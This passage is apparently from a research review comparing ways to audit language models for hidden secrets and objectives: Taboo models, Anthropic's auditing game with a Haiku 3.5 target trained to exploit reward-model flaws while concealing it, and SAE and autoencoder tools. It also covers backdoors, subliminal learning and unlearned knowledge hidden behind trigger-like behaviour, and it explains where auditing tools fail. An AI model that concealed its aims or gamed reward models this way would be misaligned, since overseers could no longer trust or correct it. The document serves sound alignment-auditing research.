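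They left out words that the reply contained and scored each remaining word by its average probability across the reply's tokens. If "smile" has a probability of 0.5 at four of a reply's 50 tokens and zero at the others, it scores 0.04, and it ranks first if every other unused word scores lower.

The second internal method used an SAE with about 16,000 features, trained on the same layer of the original Gemma model. The researchers took the features with the highest average activation over the reply and converted them into words with a prepared table.

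With one guess per reply, each internal method found 35% of the words. With five guesses per reply, the logit lens found 75% and the SAE 55%. Cywiński and colleagues conclude that both are promising. But five guesses on each of ten replies allow up to 50 different words, while Gemma 3 had at most ten guesses. With equal numbers of guesses, each internal method found 35% and Gemma 3 found 95%. The difference between the logit lens and the SAE, 15 models compared with 11, could easily be chance.

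An auditor who didn't know the secret would also have to decide which guess to believe. The most frequent guess over the ten replies was correct for 80% of the models when Gemma 3 guessed from the hints, 25% with the logit lens and 10% with the SAE. The researchers also relied on known secrets to choose layer 32, which they picked because the secret word often appeared there.

Cywiński and colleagues rightly put little weight on the success of Gemma 3, because a Taboo model has to describe its secret in every reply, whereas the replies of a model with a hidden objective would not need to contain hints. The test also favors the logit lens because the secret is always a single token, and a motive that takes a sentence to state could not appear at the top of a list of tokens.

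### The 2025 auditing game

In 2025, Anthropic published a test with a more complex secret. The target was a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to cater to the preferences of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training in place of human raters. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later reused the target, describe two stages of training. The target first trained on text that included documents about an invented University of Oxford study, which lists 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some are harmless, such as favoring chocolate in recipes, and others are dangerous, such as avoiding advice to see a doctor. The target then learned to act on 47 of these preferences without revealing that it was doing so.

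Anyone who talks to the target for long enough will notice some of its odd habits. The secret is their common cause, which is that the target is exploiting what it has learned about flaws in reward models. Someone who found 20 habits but not this cause would not have found the secret.

Four teams of researchers investigated the target without knowing its objective. Three had access to the model's weights and training data, so they could inspect SAE features and analyze the data as well as study the model's behavior. All three found the objective. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find it.

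Four teams are too few to show which tool led to success, especially since the successful teams had both the weights and the data. Later work suggests that the data mattered most. According to Anthropic, the interpretability tools that helped in earlier versions of the game did so by leading the auditor back to the training data. If an SAE feature is active while the target adds chocolate to a recipe, and the passages that activate it most strongly include some from the invented study, the auditor can read the secret in those passages.

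A follow-up by Bricken and colleagues, which used AI agents as auditors, supports this explanation. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the target, but failed with one whose training data lacked the invented study. The SAE may therefore have served mainly as a complicated way to search the training text. Such a search would be little help in finding a motive that the target had pieced together from many documents, none of which stated it. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* later announced an open-source replication of the target, so outsiders can try other tools on it.

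### One auditor with SAEs and an autoencoder

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the Haiku 3.5 target to an AI auditor that could use SAE features, readouts from a natural language autoencoder, or neither. Their benchmark is therefore the most direct comparison of the two routes, although its units are SAE features rather than neurons. They trained the SAE and the autoencoder on the same layer, using general text that did not include the Oxford documents.

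The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it was unaware of the published auditing game. In each run, it prompted the target, used its available tools, and wrote a report on the odd behaviors and their root cause. Some versions of the auditor could also search the target's training data.

Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports. To win, a report had to establish that the target knows its habits exploit documented flaws in reward models. An earlier version of the grader gave too little credit for evidence from a model's internals, so the researchers added a clause to its instructions. Two of them then graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the instructions until the grader's decisions matched their own. The added clause is reasonable, since the benchmark is meant to test such evidence, but it can only help auditors that have tools for reading internals.

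Anthropic reports that, without training data, auditors who had the autoencoder that describes activations in sentences won 12% to 15% of the time. Those without it won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) did not reliably help in any condition. It revealed features for single habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias. In a typical win, the auditor got the target model to show one of its habits, then read the descriptions of its activations across the reply. Some of these described the behavior as a known reward-model bias, most often at the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

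The autoencoder made a clear difference, but the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time. Repeating the audit ten times would raise the chance of at least one success to 75% if each run independently had a 13% chance of success, compared with 26% if the chance were 3%. But even at the higher rate, only about one of the ten reports would be correct on average, and the auditor would need some way to recognize it.

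Access to the right data helped more than either kind of internal tool. When the auditor could search only the text from the first stage of training, it often looked for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately, so the autoencoder added nothing. With the data from both stages, the auditor did worse because it expected the cause to lie in the second stage and searched mainly there. In that case, the autoencoder raised the success rate. The autoencoder helped most when the auditor had no data to search or was searching in the wrong place.

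The result also depended on which layer the autoencoder read. The researchers used a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. When they trained autoencoders on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, the readouts mentioned specific habits but not reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose and might have to train several autoencoders. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Reading also takes a lot of compute, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to read every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

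### Neurons before and after finetuning

Neurons need no such training, and an auditor who has a model from before and after finetuning can compare them one by one. Shone and Dunlap did this in their second study, using models with three kinds of planted behavior:

- A backdoor makes a model behave differently when its input contains a particular trigger.
- In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, makes a model harmful on unrelated subjects too.
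- In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's output, although that output never mentions the trait.

The researchers looked for the neurons behind each trained behavior and built auditing methods that find the behavior from the model's weights. Their summary gives no success rate, so it is unclear how much the neurons help an auditor.

One of their findings is that finetuning reuses functions the neurons already had, which would make such audits much easier. An auditor could keep the base model's neuron descriptions and read only the ones for the neurons that changed most. If one in a thousand of the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B changed noticeably, there would be about 460 descriptions to read. If finetuning instead gave neurons new functions, the auditor would have to describe those neurons again before learning anything from the comparison.

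The methods that worked best in the other tests would probably fail on backdoors and subliminal learning. Questioning a model will not reveal a backdoor unless someone happens to use the trigger. Searching the training data will not reveal a subliminal trait, because the data don't mention it. The weights change in both cases, but it is possible to find the change without understanding it, as Astra's wrong explanations of the poisoned models showed.

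Shone and Dunlap also compared models before and after unlearning, where the secret is knowledge the model was supposed to lose. They used public models trained to forget the cybersecurity part of WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. Methods whose effects generalized appeared to work somewhat like a backdoor, which suggests that a model could hide the knowledge by detecting the forbidden subject and behaving differently when it comes up.

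Comparing a finetuned model with its base model may work better on planted secrets than elsewhere. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) subtracted a base model's activations from those of its finetuned version. They found that finetuning on a narrow subject biases the activations so strongly that simple tools can reveal the subject. They suspect that the models overfit, adapting too closely to a small set of examples. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the finetuning data largely removed this bias. The researchers warn that narrowly finetuned models may be unrealistic stand-ins for models with broader training, such as chat models.

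This also matters for the Taboo models, which were trained for up to ten passes through conversations about a single word. "Smile" may be prominent in such a model's activations partly because its recent training data contained little except hints about smiles. The Haiku 3.5 target is probably less affected, because its training covered dozens of behaviors and included reinforcement learning, but its secret still came from a set of documents written to plant it.

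### The results in one table

| Study | Auditor's method and access | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Cywiński and colleagues, 20 Taboo models | Direct questions | 0% |
| | Prompts designed to trick the model | 17.5% |
| | Forced start to the reply, after three turns | 70% |
| | Another model guessing from the hints | 95% |
| | Logit lens, one guess per reply | 35% |
| | Logit lens, five guesses per reply | 75% |
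| | SAE features, one guess per reply | 35% |
| | SAE features, five guesses per reply | 55% |
| Anthropic, 2025 auditing game | Human teams with weights and training data | 3 of 3 teams |
| | Human team that could only query the model | 0 of 1 team |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, same kind of target | AI agent with the autoencoder, no training data | 12–15% |
| | AI agent without the autoencoder, no training data | Under 3% |
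| Shone and Dunlap, finetuned models | Neurons compared with the base model | Helpful, no rate given |

The percentages for the Taboo models and the autoencoder benchmark aren't comparable. The Taboo percentage is the share of models for which a list of up to 50 words included the right one. In the benchmark, every run had the same target, and a run succeeded only if its report explained the target's motive. The 35% for SAE features on the Taboo models therefore doesn't show that SAEs are better than the autoencoder, which succeeded at most 15% of the time on a harder problem.

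The 2025 game and the benchmark had the same kind of target, but the game used teams of people with training data, while the benchmark used a single AI agent without it. The benchmark also can't be compared directly with the earlier tests of AI auditors, which used a different auditor model and different software to run it. The fairest comparison in the table is between the two benchmark rows, where the auditor, target and grading were the same. Shone and Dunlap's auditor also had the base model, which no other method in the table used.

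### Inside information or better guesses

The autoencoder's advantage could have come from information in the target's activations, but there are two other possibilities.

One possible explanation is that the secret came from the verbalizer's own weights. The verbalizer began as a copy of the target, which had already learned about the Oxford study, so it might mention reward-model bias whatever activation it receives. The later layer's results count against the simplest version of this explanation, because the verbalizer for that layer should have had the same knowledge but did not mention reward models. A more direct test would be to give the verbalizer activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5. If it still mentioned reward-model bias, those mentions would not be evidence about the target's activations.

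The source hardly matters to someone who only wants to know what the target has learned, because the verbalizer's knowledge came from the target. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the result as autoencoder training drawing out the target's latent knowledge. But the source does matter for the claim that the target represents its habit as a reward-model bias while adding chocolate to a recipe. The target could know about the Oxford study and still add the chocolate out of habit.

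The other possibility is that the readouts helped by suggesting a hypothesis. An auditor that has noticed the model's strange fondness for chocolate may never think of reward models, and a single mention of them could prompt the right questions. One could test this by giving an auditor without internal tools a list of 20 possible motives that included the right one. If it then won as often as the auditor with the autoencoder, the benefit would come mostly from having the hypothesis.

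Some evidence suggests that the readouts mainly supplied hypotheses to test. The autoencoder did not significantly increase the number of odd habits that the auditor found, and it mostly helped connect a habit the auditor had already seen to the broader concept. Supplying hypotheses would still be valuable, because an auditor can test a good one without relying on the readout it came from. For example, the auditor could tell the target that reward models also like answers that mention birds, and see whether the target begins to mention them.

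Plain questioning was better at revealing the models' behavior than what they had learned to conceal. Direct questions never got a Taboo model to reveal its word, and the only team in the 2025 game that could only query the model failed. But conversation alone revealed the Haiku target's habits, and indirect methods got the secret word from most of the Taboo models. An auditor without access to the Taboo models' internals should have asked for more hints.
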